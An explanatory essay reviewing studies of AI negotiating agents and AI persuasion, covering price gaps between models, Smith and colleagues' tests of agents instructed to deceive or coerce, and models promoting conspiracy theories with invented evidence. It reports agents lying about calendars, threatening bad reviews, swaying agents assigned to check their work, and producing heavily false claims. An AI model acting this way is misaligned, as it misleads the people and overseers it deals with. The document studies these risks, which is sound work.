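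The competition gave everyone the same model, but real buyers and sellers will often have different ones. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what happens when they do, using employees' own belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, and each received a $100 budget. Their agents advertised and haggled on Slack without asking anyone to approve the deals. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met to hand over the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

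All the agents in that market ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most advanced model. Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market, in which nobody exchanged goods. In two of these, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. A broken folding bike, with the same seller and buyer both times, sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought it for $2.45 less. Each difference is about a fifth of the median price, which was $12. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

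The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 those with Haiku. That split could easily be due to chance, but 28 people are too few to rule out a real preference.

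Such a loss is hard to see partly because buyers don't know the seller's reservation price. Someone who would have paid £900 for the piano and gets it for £850 may be delighted to have saved £50. He never learns that the seller would have taken £600, or that a better agent would have got it for £700. The same problem would affect the users in Microsoft's shopping test, whose agents paid close to the highest price they would accept.

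*Project Deal* was a small trial among colleagues who volunteered and had little to lose. Anthropic also cautions that the price differences may overstate Opus's advantage if Opus simply found better opportunities. But it notes that Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions about model size and negotiating skill.

Telling an agent to bargain hard did not make up for a weaker model. Aggressive instructions had no significant effect on whether an item sold or on what a buyer paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices. These results seem to conflict with those of the competition, where only the instructions differed, possibly because the competitors had days to test and refine their instructions, while the employees gave theirs in an interview of less than ten minutes.

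If a stronger model gets better prices, people have a reason to pay for one. Suppose one costs £20 and moves the price of the piano by £50 in its user's favour. If only the buyer has one, he pays £700 instead of £750, so he is £30 better off after the fee and the seller is £50 worse off. If she then gets one too, the price returns to £750 and both have spent £20 for nothing. Neither would want to give theirs up, because losing £20 is better than losing £50. This is another prisoner's dilemma, and it is worst for someone who can't afford the £20.

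Both sides might still benefit from stronger agents if those agents find good deals that weaker ones would miss. The two extra deals per person in *Project Deal* may be an example, but the people with Haiku might otherwise have made those deals.

### Lies, threats and failed talks

A stronger agent could also get better terms by misleading or threatening the other side. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared these methods in a task much like the one Anna gave her assistant. Two agents had to agree on a meeting time for their users. One of them, the influencer, scored 1 for its preferred slot, 0.5 for another acceptable slot, and 0 for an inconvenient slot or no agreement.

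Smith and colleagues tested six models as influencers and three as targets, running each pairing 100 times with each instruction. The influencer was told to negotiate fairly, to persuade without lying, to deceive, or to coerce the target with threats and penalties. In the baseline runs, where it was told to negotiate fairly, it got its preferred slot only 2.7% of the time.

| Instruction | Got the preferred slot | No meeting | Highest possible average score |
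|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% | 0.51 |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% | 0.78 |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% | 0.54 |

The last column follows from the other two if every remaining run ended with an acceptable slot. For persuasion, that gives 0.363 + 0.5 × 0.288, or about 0.51. An influencer that always compromised would score 0.50, so influencers using persuasion or coercion gained little over that, despite all the preferred slots they won. Deception raised the average score by about 0.28 over the baseline. It helped in 15 of the 18 pairings and did significant harm in none.

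Most of the failed talks involved Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the target. When an influencer tried to persuade it, Sonnet tended to offer a compromise, which the influencer turned down. Persuasion lowered the influencer's score in five of the six pairings with Sonnet, but raised it in seven of the twelve with the other two targets. The 2017 bot had the same trouble when people walked away. The failures under coercion may be somewhat overstated, because those talks were limited to eight messages instead of twelve, and some might have ended in a deal if they had been longer.

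Deception probably did so well partly because a target can't easily reject a false statement about a calendar it can't see, whereas it can disagree with an argument or refuse to give in to a threat. The lies may also have caused fewer breakdowns than the seller's invented offer could, because they left the target with a slot it was willing to accept. Smith and colleagues found that AI agents could also sway other agents assigned to check their work.

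These results measure what models can do rather than what they tend to do, and some models rarely made threats even when instructed to coerce the other agent. Claude Opus 4.6 made threats in 17 of its 2,221 coercion runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 of its 2,240. All of these threats came in the scheduling task and were to give the other agent a bad review or report it.

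## How persuasive are AI systems, and what makes them so?

Changes in a person's opinion are harder to measure than which of two agents got the better slot when bargaining over a meeting, because people's answers drift for many reasons. Suppose researchers want to know how well a chatbot can argue for a lower voting age. They ask 200 people to rate their agreement from 0 to 100, then randomly assign half to discuss the voting age with the chatbot and half to a control conversation about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. Afterwards everyone rates the proposal again.

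If the first group's average rises from 50 to 62 and the control group's from 50 to 51, the persuasive effect is 62 − 51, or 11 percentage points. The control group's one-point rise might come from thinking about the question twice, so it isn't counted as part of the chatbot's effect. Random assignment is needed because people who choose to discuss politics with a chatbot may be easier or harder to persuade than people who don't. The same average effect could result from everyone moving by 11 points, or from one person in five moving by 55 while the others didn't move.

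### Laypeople, debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used this method to compare AI systems with skilled people. They ran four experiments, in which persuaders held 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The first three experiments covered ten British policy questions. Software matched each participant with an AI system or a human persuader, without revealing which, and the two exchanged text messages for a median of 14 minutes. The AI systems were six commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade by providing information.

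Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effects with a statistical model of this form:

rating after = b × rating before + issue + condition + earlier conversations + persuader + participant + error

The condition term estimates the persuasive effect. The persuader and participant terms keep one gifted debater, or one participant who took part many times, from being treated as strong evidence about everyone.

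| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople selected by tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The selected laypeople were the best of 1,154 who competed in a four-round persuasion tournament. The canvassers, from a British fundraising firm, had held a median of about 10,000 such conversations. The debaters included four world champions. They chose the ten policies themselves, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Among participants who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person, depending on the group of persuaders.

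No individual clearly beat the AI systems either. The highest estimate for any one person was 9.9 points, against 13.9 for AI. These estimates allow for luck by moving each person's result towards their group's average, which also makes an exceptionally persuasive person harder to spot. Without the adjustment, 3 of 318 estimates were significantly above AI's. If everyone had been exactly as persuasive as AI, about 16 would have been significantly above it by chance.

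Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours with a coaching tool. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims. But their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance, and AI still led by 4.1 points. (The lead before coaching was 6.0 points on the same basis. The table's figure is lower because it uses a single estimate of AI's effect for all three experiments.)

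Slowing the AI down did close the gap. Debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI systems averaged 294 words and answered in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to about 92 seconds and 55 words, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, give or take 1.7. The models didn't follow length instructions exactly, so the researchers reset each model's target every day:

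next target = (E − pM) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned sample already collected. If the debaters averaged 51 words and a model had averaged 60 over the first half of the sample, the model's next target was (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5, or 42 words.

The tie suggests that AI won by writing more in the time available, rather than by arguing better word for word. At an ordinary speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, a debater could have said nearly 240 words in the time it took to type 54, so the gap might be much smaller in speech. The platform also stopped people from pasting in text or typing while they waited for a reply, which kept AI-written text out of the human messages but slowed the human persuaders further. The human persuaders were all strangers to the people they talked to, so the experiments can't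 show whether AI would be more persuasive than a friend or a family doctor.

### Why did earlier studies find a draw?

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no difference between language models and people. They made 12 comparisons from these studies and put them on a common scale called Hedges' g:

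g = J × (AI's average − people's average) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the outcomes vary, and J is a small correction for sample size. The pooled g was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, the pooled estimate is a lead of half a point for AI, and the upper end of the interval is a lead of a little over two points.

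Seven of the 12 comparisons in the meta-analysis tested a single written message instead of a conversation. Five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the search for studies ended in May 2025. The results also varied far more than chance would explain, so their average is a poor guide to any particular setting.

Hölbling and colleagues tried to find out which features make AI persuasive by analysing the type of model, the format and the topic together. Their analysis suggested that conversations are more persuasive than single messages, but also that GPT-3 is more persuasive than GPT-4. The GPT-3 result is hard to believe and may well come from fitting five factors to 12 data points, a risk they acknowledge.

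One of the seven studies did find AI more persuasive than people. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a quiz with two possible answers to each question while a persuader argued for one of them. They chose the answer Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders who were offered a bonus for succeeding. The persuaders argued for the right answer on about half the questions and the wrong one on the rest, so a quiz taker who ignored them would still have agreed with them about half the time. Claude therefore raised agreement by about 17 percentage points, and the human persuaders raised it by about 10.

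In another early study, *This House Debates AI* (2026), Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues set Meta's Llama 3.1 405B against 20 experienced debaters in 100 formal debates, and the model won 51.2% of them. The judges generally scored the model higher than the debaters on clarity and confidence, but about the same on convincingness.

How persuasive an AI system appears also depends on the human opponent it is compared with. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared chatbot conversations of up to 500 seconds with 30- to 60-second videos of human advocates. A chatbot that wins such a comparison may do so because it had more time. The 2026 experiments with debaters are a better test of persuasive skill because both sides had a conversation, and one version also equalised speed and length.

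### What raises a model's persuasiveness?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, *Science*) investigates why some models persuade better than others, which comparing AI with people doesn't explain. The three experiments covered 19 models and 707 political issues, with 76,977 participants in the UK.

| Change | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
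| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| Choosing replies by predicted effect, in open models | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies by predicted effect, in commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

Larger models were more persuasive, but the gains were modest. Each tenfold increase in computing power added about 1.6 points, so a hundredfold increase would add about 3.2. Two versions of GPT-4o released about seven months apart differed by more than that. They seem to have differed only in post-training, the stage after a model has learned from a large body of text, when further training shapes how it answers. OpenAI hasn't revealed what it changed, so the comparison doesn't show which change made the newer version more persuasive.

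Hackenburg and colleagues also trained directly for persuasion, using 56,283 conversations to teach a version of GPT-4o to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the program sent the one predicted to shift opinion the most. The speaker in the phone-plan example makes the same calculation. This method raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, as high as the older GPT-4o. Anyone who wants a persuasive model may therefore not need access to the largest ones.

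The model's instructions also mattered. A model told only to be as persuasive as it could moved opinions by 8.3 points on average, compared with 10.6 for one told to focus on facts and evidence. Some methods that campaigners regard well did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. These included moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic questions and listening.

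Personal information made the models only slightly more persuasive, which is surprising given how much people worry about it. Some models received the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and some were also trained on details such as age and party, but the gain never exceeded one point. Models without a profile could still adapt to what the participant wrote, so the result shows only that a profile adds little to a conversation, not that reading people is unimportant for persuasion.

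Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive, respectively, than 200-word messages by the same models. Model size looked even less important in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, an earlier experiment with 24 models and 25,982 Americans, possibly because each participant in the AI group read just one message rather than having a conversation.

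### Is it the number of facts?

Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that many of these gains come from claim density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation, which they measured in both studies. In the 2025 study, each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, and claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions. In the 2026 experiments, the AI systems made about 37 claims per conversation, but only about 12 when they had to write like debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect.

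A logarithm means that doubling the number of claims helps equally at any level, so going from 3 claims to 6 is worth as much as going from 18 to 36. The 2026 data don't reveal why more claims would help. Each might add a little weight, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. A third possibility is that a longer list is more likely to include the argument that a particular person finds convincing. If each claim had a 5% chance of being that argument, the chance that at least one of n claims succeeds would be

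1 − 0.95ⁿ

This gives 14% for 3 claims, 46% for 12 and 85% for 37. It is also consistent with the small benefit of personal information, since a persuader who can try dozens of arguments has less need to guess which one will work.

All this evidence is correlational, because nobody randomly assigned the number of claims alone. An instruction to use facts also changes a message's length and tone. The limits on speed and length changed the number of claims, but they also made people wait. Participants rated the slower AI about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, which fits the theory. But they also enjoyed the conversation less and felt less understood.

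The coached debaters are harder for the theory to explain. Their 54% increase amounted to 1.6 claims, which implies a rise from about 3 per conversation to about 4.6. The slowed-down AI made more than twice as many claims but was no more persuasive. Either its claims were individually less persuasive than the debaters' claims, or something other than the number of claims made the debaters as persuasive as the AI. Liu and colleagues had proposed another explanation for AI's advantage, that models write with more conviction than people do. The 2026 data don't support it, since AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, and adjusting for such language didn't reduce its lead.

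*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) came closer to a causal test by randomly varying what GPT-4 could say as it argued against a conspiracy theory that the participant believed. Belief fell by 10.9 points in the ordinary version, but by only 3.8 when the model was told to persuade without evidence or reasoning. It fell by 11.6 points when the model was told to inform rather than persuade. Facts and arguments therefore seem to cause much of the effect, at least for belief in conspiracy theories.

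The same experiment gives less support to the idea that the number of facts matters. Asking for short replies reduced the claims from 26.2 to 17.7 per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, this should have weakened the effect by about 2.6 points, but belief fell by 13.8 points, slightly more than in the ordinary version. The uncertainty range for the difference runs from 1.5 points weaker to 6.9 points stronger, so a weakening of 2.6 points looks unlikely. A logarithmic relationship would predict a smaller weakening, which the experiment could easily have missed.

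Newer models may make more claims even when no one tries to increase the number. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used the same persuasion prompt as the 2025 study with a newer model and counted 2.01 claims per message, up from 0.70 in the earlier study. This wasn't a controlled comparison of the two models, and the extra claims don't necessarily make the newer one more persuasive.

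### What happens to accuracy

An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, rated 81% of the models' claims in the 2025 study as accurate. But accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In one experiment, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56%. Choosing replies by their predicted effect also lowered the open models' accuracy, but only by about 2 percentage points.

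The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved opinions by 15.9 points. With these combinations, AI made an average of 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. Across all conditions, it averaged 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. Conversations in the most persuasive conditions therefore averaged between six and seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one across all conditions.

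The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose researchers worked on the study, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that a model that has to keep producing facts may run out of reliable ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it became no more persuasive, but its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether inventing facts helps.

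People in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments were poor at noticing the errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up." Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

This makes it harder to call the conversations rational persuasion, even though they consisted largely of reasons and evidence. Thirty-seven claims in 14 minutes is about one every 23 seconds, and few people could examine the evidence that fast.

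### From opinions to actions

People can agree with an argument without acting on it, so the fourth of the 2026 experiments measured donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. They increased the average donation by 6.6p compared with a control conversation. Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what donations achieve, increased it by 21.3p.

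AI was therefore more than three times as effective, measured by the increase in donations rather than the total given. Participants could also give away at most £1, which the researchers had just given them. A canvasser who usually works face to face might do better on a doorstep than in a chat window, and someone asked for £10 a month from their own income might resist both the AI and the canvasser.

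Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured a slightly more demanding act, signing a real petition. To sign, participants had to go to another website, enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

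The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight sets of instructions in the second. With so few conditions, a moderate link could have gone unnoticed. But the instruction to use facts about the issue, which was among the best for changing opinions, produced the smallest increase in signatures (16.2 points). Combining all the methods produced the largest (23.7 points).

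The two effects may involve different people. Opinions changed mostly among participants who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who did. Supporters already have reasons to sign and may only need to be asked. If so, claim density helps to explain how AI changes people's minds but not how it gets them to act. Research that measures only opinions could then be misleading about which methods and models most influence behaviour.

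In all of these experiments, the researchers paid volunteers to take part, and a campaign can't count on as much attention from voters. Payment may not fully explain the volunteers' attention, because participants in the 2025 study could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, and the average conversation lasted seven. Still, they had signed up for a survey and set aside the time, unlike someone who opens an unexpected message from a political party.

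### How long does the effect last?

Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month after the first of the 2025 experiments. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in their experiments with debaters and canvassers, and 2,782 of them rated the policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. In this group, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

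Hackenburg and colleagues hadn't planned this follow-up, but the small lasting effect suggests that participants hadn't only been telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear. If they had, their ratings would probably not have stayed higher for months. AI also kept a 1.5-point lead over people. The effect on donations did not last, as neither the AI nor the canvassers detectably influenced donations from a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later.

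The effects of shorter conversations can fade faster. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats spent five minutes with a chatbot discussing how Republicans think about environmental policy. A week later, only a weak effect on their warmth towards Republicans remained, about 0.15 standard deviations.

People can talk to a chatbot every day, and nobody has yet tested whether the small lasting effects of each conversation accumulate. If each conversation had a lasting effect of 1.9 points and these simply added up, the lasting effect of seven conversations would be about as large as the immediate effect of one. They might add up to less, because people can learn to distrust a persuader. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, Claude's influence shrank over the ten questions, while the human persuaders' did not. But Claude was arguing for the wrong answer about half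 the time, so the quiz takers had good reason to distrust it.

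## Are AI systems as persuasive for falsehoods as for truths?

People are often thought to hold on to conspiracy theories despite counter-evidence because the theories satisfy a need, such as for certainty or control, that facts can't. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested a simpler explanation, that believers had rarely seen evidence that addressed their particular reasons.

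Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed, gave their evidence for it, and rated the theory from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). GPT-4 Turbo read the description and then tried to talk the participant out of the belief over three rounds of conversation, which took a little over eight minutes on average. A control group discussed a neutral topic with the same model. Belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second, about a fifth of its starting level in both. In the first experiment, 27.4% of the people who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group.

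Costello and colleagues contacted the first group again after ten days and two months, and found no significant loss of the effect. The effects of debunking therefore seem to last longer than those of political persuasion, where less than half of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

These figures come from the original analysis, which contained errors. In June 2026, *Science* published *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, in which Phelan explains that the analysis had applied the screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added spliced rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now include 2,044 believers, down from 2,190, and their summary still gives a reduction of about 20% that lasts two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and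 his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

Old conspiracy theories may have been easy for the model to rebut, since people have been publishing rebuttals of them for decades. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes a harder test on 1,514 Americans who held conspiratorial beliefs about the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 or the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The experiments ran soon after each event, when even investigators knew little, and a chatbot could still reduce belief.

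### The same method in reverse

A model that can find the most convincing facts against a theory might be as good at finding, or inventing, the most convincing case for it. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only those who rated it between 25 and 75. They randomly assigned the model to argue against the theory ("debunking") or for it ("bunking"). In three of the experiments, its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent form warned them that what they read might be inaccurate.

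The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that the research organisation FAR.AI had retrained to refuse as little as possible, and the second used the ordinary version. Both could raise and lower belief substantially, with no detectable difference between the two directions. The fourth experiment used newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points and lowered it by 17.1, Grok 4 raised it by 20.9 and lowered it by 18.5, and Gemini 3 Pro raised it by 16.1 and lowered it by 25.3. The three averages come to 20.1 points up and 20.3 down. (The fourth model, GPT-5.2, behaved so differently that it needs separate treatment below.)

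A tie in these figures doesn't quite prove that truth has no advantage, because none of the experiments had a control group. If B and D are the true effects of bunking and debunking, and people's ratings would have drifted towards belief by d anyway, then

measured bunking = B + d
measured debunking = D − d

A drift of 2 points towards belief would make a 4-point advantage for debunking look like a tie. The control groups in the 2024 study drifted slightly away from belief, which would instead hide an advantage for bunking, but they consisted of believers, whose belief had more room to fall. A small advantage in either direction could therefore have gone unnoticed, but probably not a large one.

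Participants rated the AI's arguments as stronger, more informative and more collaborative when it promoted a conspiracy theory than when it debunked one, and their trust in generative AI rose more. The size of this difference is uncertain. Pooling the four experiments gave gaps of 0.23 standard deviations for the ratings and 0.09 for trust, but the sentence reporting these figures has debunking as the better-rated side, which contradicts the rest of the paper. This may be a slip, or the pattern may not have held in the pooled data. Neither explanation suggests that people reliably rate an AI lower or trust it less for misleading them.

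In Liu and colleagues' quiz, which had checkable answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have been about as persuasive for falsehoods as for truths. Quiz takers chose its answer 88.6% of the time when it argued for the right one and 45.7% when it argued for the wrong one, but many would have chosen the right answer without help. If people working alone got 71% right, and so 29% wrong, Claude's honest arguments added about 18 percentage points to the share choosing its answer, and its deceptive ones about 17. If people did better than that alone, the falsehoods may have moved them more. Claude's lead over paid human persuaders was also larger for wrong answers (10.3 points) than for right ones (3.5), although honest human persuaders already succeeded 85% of the time, which left Claude little room to do better.

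### Where debunking did better

Debunking and bunking changed beliefs by about the same amount on average, but debunking produced more very large changes. One possible reason is that a single fact can rule out a theory, whereas suggestive evidence rarely makes an uncertain person sure of it.

Corrections also worked. Everyone in the bunking groups learned afterwards that the AI had probably given them false information, then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o instructed to rebut each false claim. They typically ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. In the fourth experiment, people in the debunking group also had a corrective conversation, which did not weaken the effect of the debunking.

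Few people misled outside a laboratory will get a correction like this, which came immediately and from a model that had access to the whole conversation and the first model's secret instructions. The two-month result applies only to debunking. Nobody knows how long a belief created by bunking would last without a correction, because the researchers had an ethical duty to correct everyone.

Debunking had its clearest advantage over bunking in what people were willing to say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and each time rated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would probably share a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would probably share one opposing it rose by 22.2. Bunking had much less effect. The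 proportion who would probably share a supportive post rose by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, though neither increase quite reached statistical significance, and Gemini produced no reliable change.

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* gives two measures of this gap. Debunking conspiracy theories shifted posting about 28 times as much as promoting them ("bunking") across all conversations, but only about three times as much in conversations where the model followed its instructions. The smaller figure is the better guide to an AI that is trying to mislead, because the larger one includes conversations in which a model told to promote a theory argued against it.

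Beliefs moved about equally far in both directions, so they can't fully explain the difference. Debunking kept its advantage even among people whose belief hadn't moved the AI's way. The researchers suggest that people are more cautious about what they share than about what they believe, because spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation. If so, debunking could matter more than bunking on a platform where bots do both. However, an imaginary post can't damage anyone's reputation, and people can act on a private belief without posting anything, for instance by refusing a vaccine.

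### What if the model has to be accurate?

The third experiment kept the ordinary GPT-4o but added an instruction to always use accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking worked as well as before, but bunking became much weaker.

In 14.8% of the bunking conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory. It often began by setting out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points. In the other 85.2%, the model did argue for the theory, but it achieved only 64% of the ordinary model's effect. Suppose that the ordinary model's effect was 12 points (it averaged 11.5 in its most accurate quarter of conversations). The instruction would then reduce it to

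0.852 × (0.64 × 12) − 0.148 × 14.4 ≈ 4.4

If the model had fully complied, the effect would have been 0.64 × 12, or about 7.7 points. On this assumption, weaker arguments account for a little over half of the reduction, and the model switching sides accounts for the rest.

The researchers ran this experiment separately instead of randomly assigning people to the accuracy instruction, and its participants were about eleven years younger on average than those in the second experiment. The comparison is still fairly convincing, because debunking should also have been less effective in a more stubborn group.

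An honest-sounding instruction still left the conspiracy theories with some persuasive power, because a model can mislead without stating anything false, which is called *paltering*. A speaker who wants to suggest that a government planned an attack can list the warnings it ignored and leave out the thousands of others it received. The listed claims would all be accurate, but the conclusion they suggest would fail a fact-check. Even with its refusals trained away, GPT-4o relied mostly on accurate claims when it argued for conspiracy theories, and only 26.5% of its claims scored as false. Some of the theories also had real evidence behind them. The participants' choices included a laboratory origin for COVID-19, which investigators have not ruled out, so promoting a conspiracy theory didn't always mean promoting a falsehood.

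The newer models differed far more in their willingness to lie. All four had permission to invent evidence and ran with their developers' standard safety settings. The table shows how they behaved when told to promote a theory.

| Model | Argued for the theory | False claims | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
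| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 openly refused in 15.6% of conversations and argued against the theory in 62.5%, so people it was supposed to mislead came away more sceptical. Weak abilities can't explain this, since GPT-5.2 was one of the most capable models available. The other three models show that developers can't count on capable models to behave this way.

The result covers only one set of instructions, and a determined user could try others or retrain a model, as researchers did with GPT-4o in the first experiment. Among the three models that mostly complied, the one that lied least was also the most persuasive. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that lying makes a model less persuasive, but a model evidently doesn't need to lie constantly to convince people.

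### Do people resist bad reasons?

AI systems may be more persuasive for truths than for falsehoods, because people are reasonably good at judging arguments and true conclusions usually have better ones. Some evidence supports this. In Costello and colleagues' *Just the Facts*, debunking was much weaker without evidence or reasoning, so people respond to reasons.

In an older experiment, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at which reasons people reject. They had 1,192 people rate headlines or trivia statements as true or false, read feedback written by GPT-3, and revise their ratings. Some saw only a verdict, while others also saw an explanation. False verdicts misled people more when they came with an explanation. But people found an explanation less credible if it didn't logically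 support the verdict, as one would expect if they can recognise a bad argument.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations moved beliefs more than honest ones, but at least one of the trivia items they print undermines this comparison. They label "The black box in a plane is black" as true and present an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are orange, so anyone "deceived" by this explanation had learned something true. With only 28 trivia statements, a few such mistakes could make deception look more powerful than it was, although they wouldn't affect the results for news headlines.

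The result about logic is compatible with the tie between bunking and debunking, because a careful listener can notice just by thinking that a reason doesn't support its conclusion, but has to look up whether the reason is true. Looking things up was as impractical here as in the political conversations. In the fourth experiment of 2026, the models wrote about 270 words a minute, roughly as fast as most adults read.

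Paltering is even harder to resist, because the facts are true and the reasoning looks sound unless people know what was left out. People may therefore be quite good at rejecting bad reasoning but still be easily misled by fluent reasoning from false or selected facts. True claims could again be more persuasive than false ones when people have time to look things up, but these experiments measured belief straight after the conversation.

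### Uncertain people and firm believers

Everyone in the 2026 experiments started out uncertain. This made the comparison fair, since there was room to move both ways, but it also selected people who were relatively easy to move. The arithmetic of probability shows why. Suppose an argument takes someone from 50% to 70% confidence. It has multiplied the odds by 7/3, from 1:1 to 7:3. The same argument would take a person who starts at 5% only to about 11%, because

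(5/95) × (7/3) ≈ 0.123, and 0.123/1.123 ≈ 0.11

The shift has shrunk from 20 points to 6, even though both people gave the argument equal weight. Real believers may also give it less weight because they know the subject, distrust the source, or would have to give up part of their identity to accept it.

The 2024 study offers some evidence about debunking in such cases. Its participants already believed their theories, and the effect was smaller for people who considered the theory more important to their worldview. Among those who gave it the highest importance rating, belief fell by only 5.8 points more than in the control group (uncertainty range 0.3 to 11.4). Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* that debunking could also reduce beliefs deeply rooted in religious and ethnic prejudice.

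There is no matching evidence for bunking. Nobody in the 2026 experiments firmly rejected their theory, so the results can't show whether an AI could create doubt in someone who does. They also can't show whether an AI could make a committed believer more extreme. The researchers list both as questions for future work.

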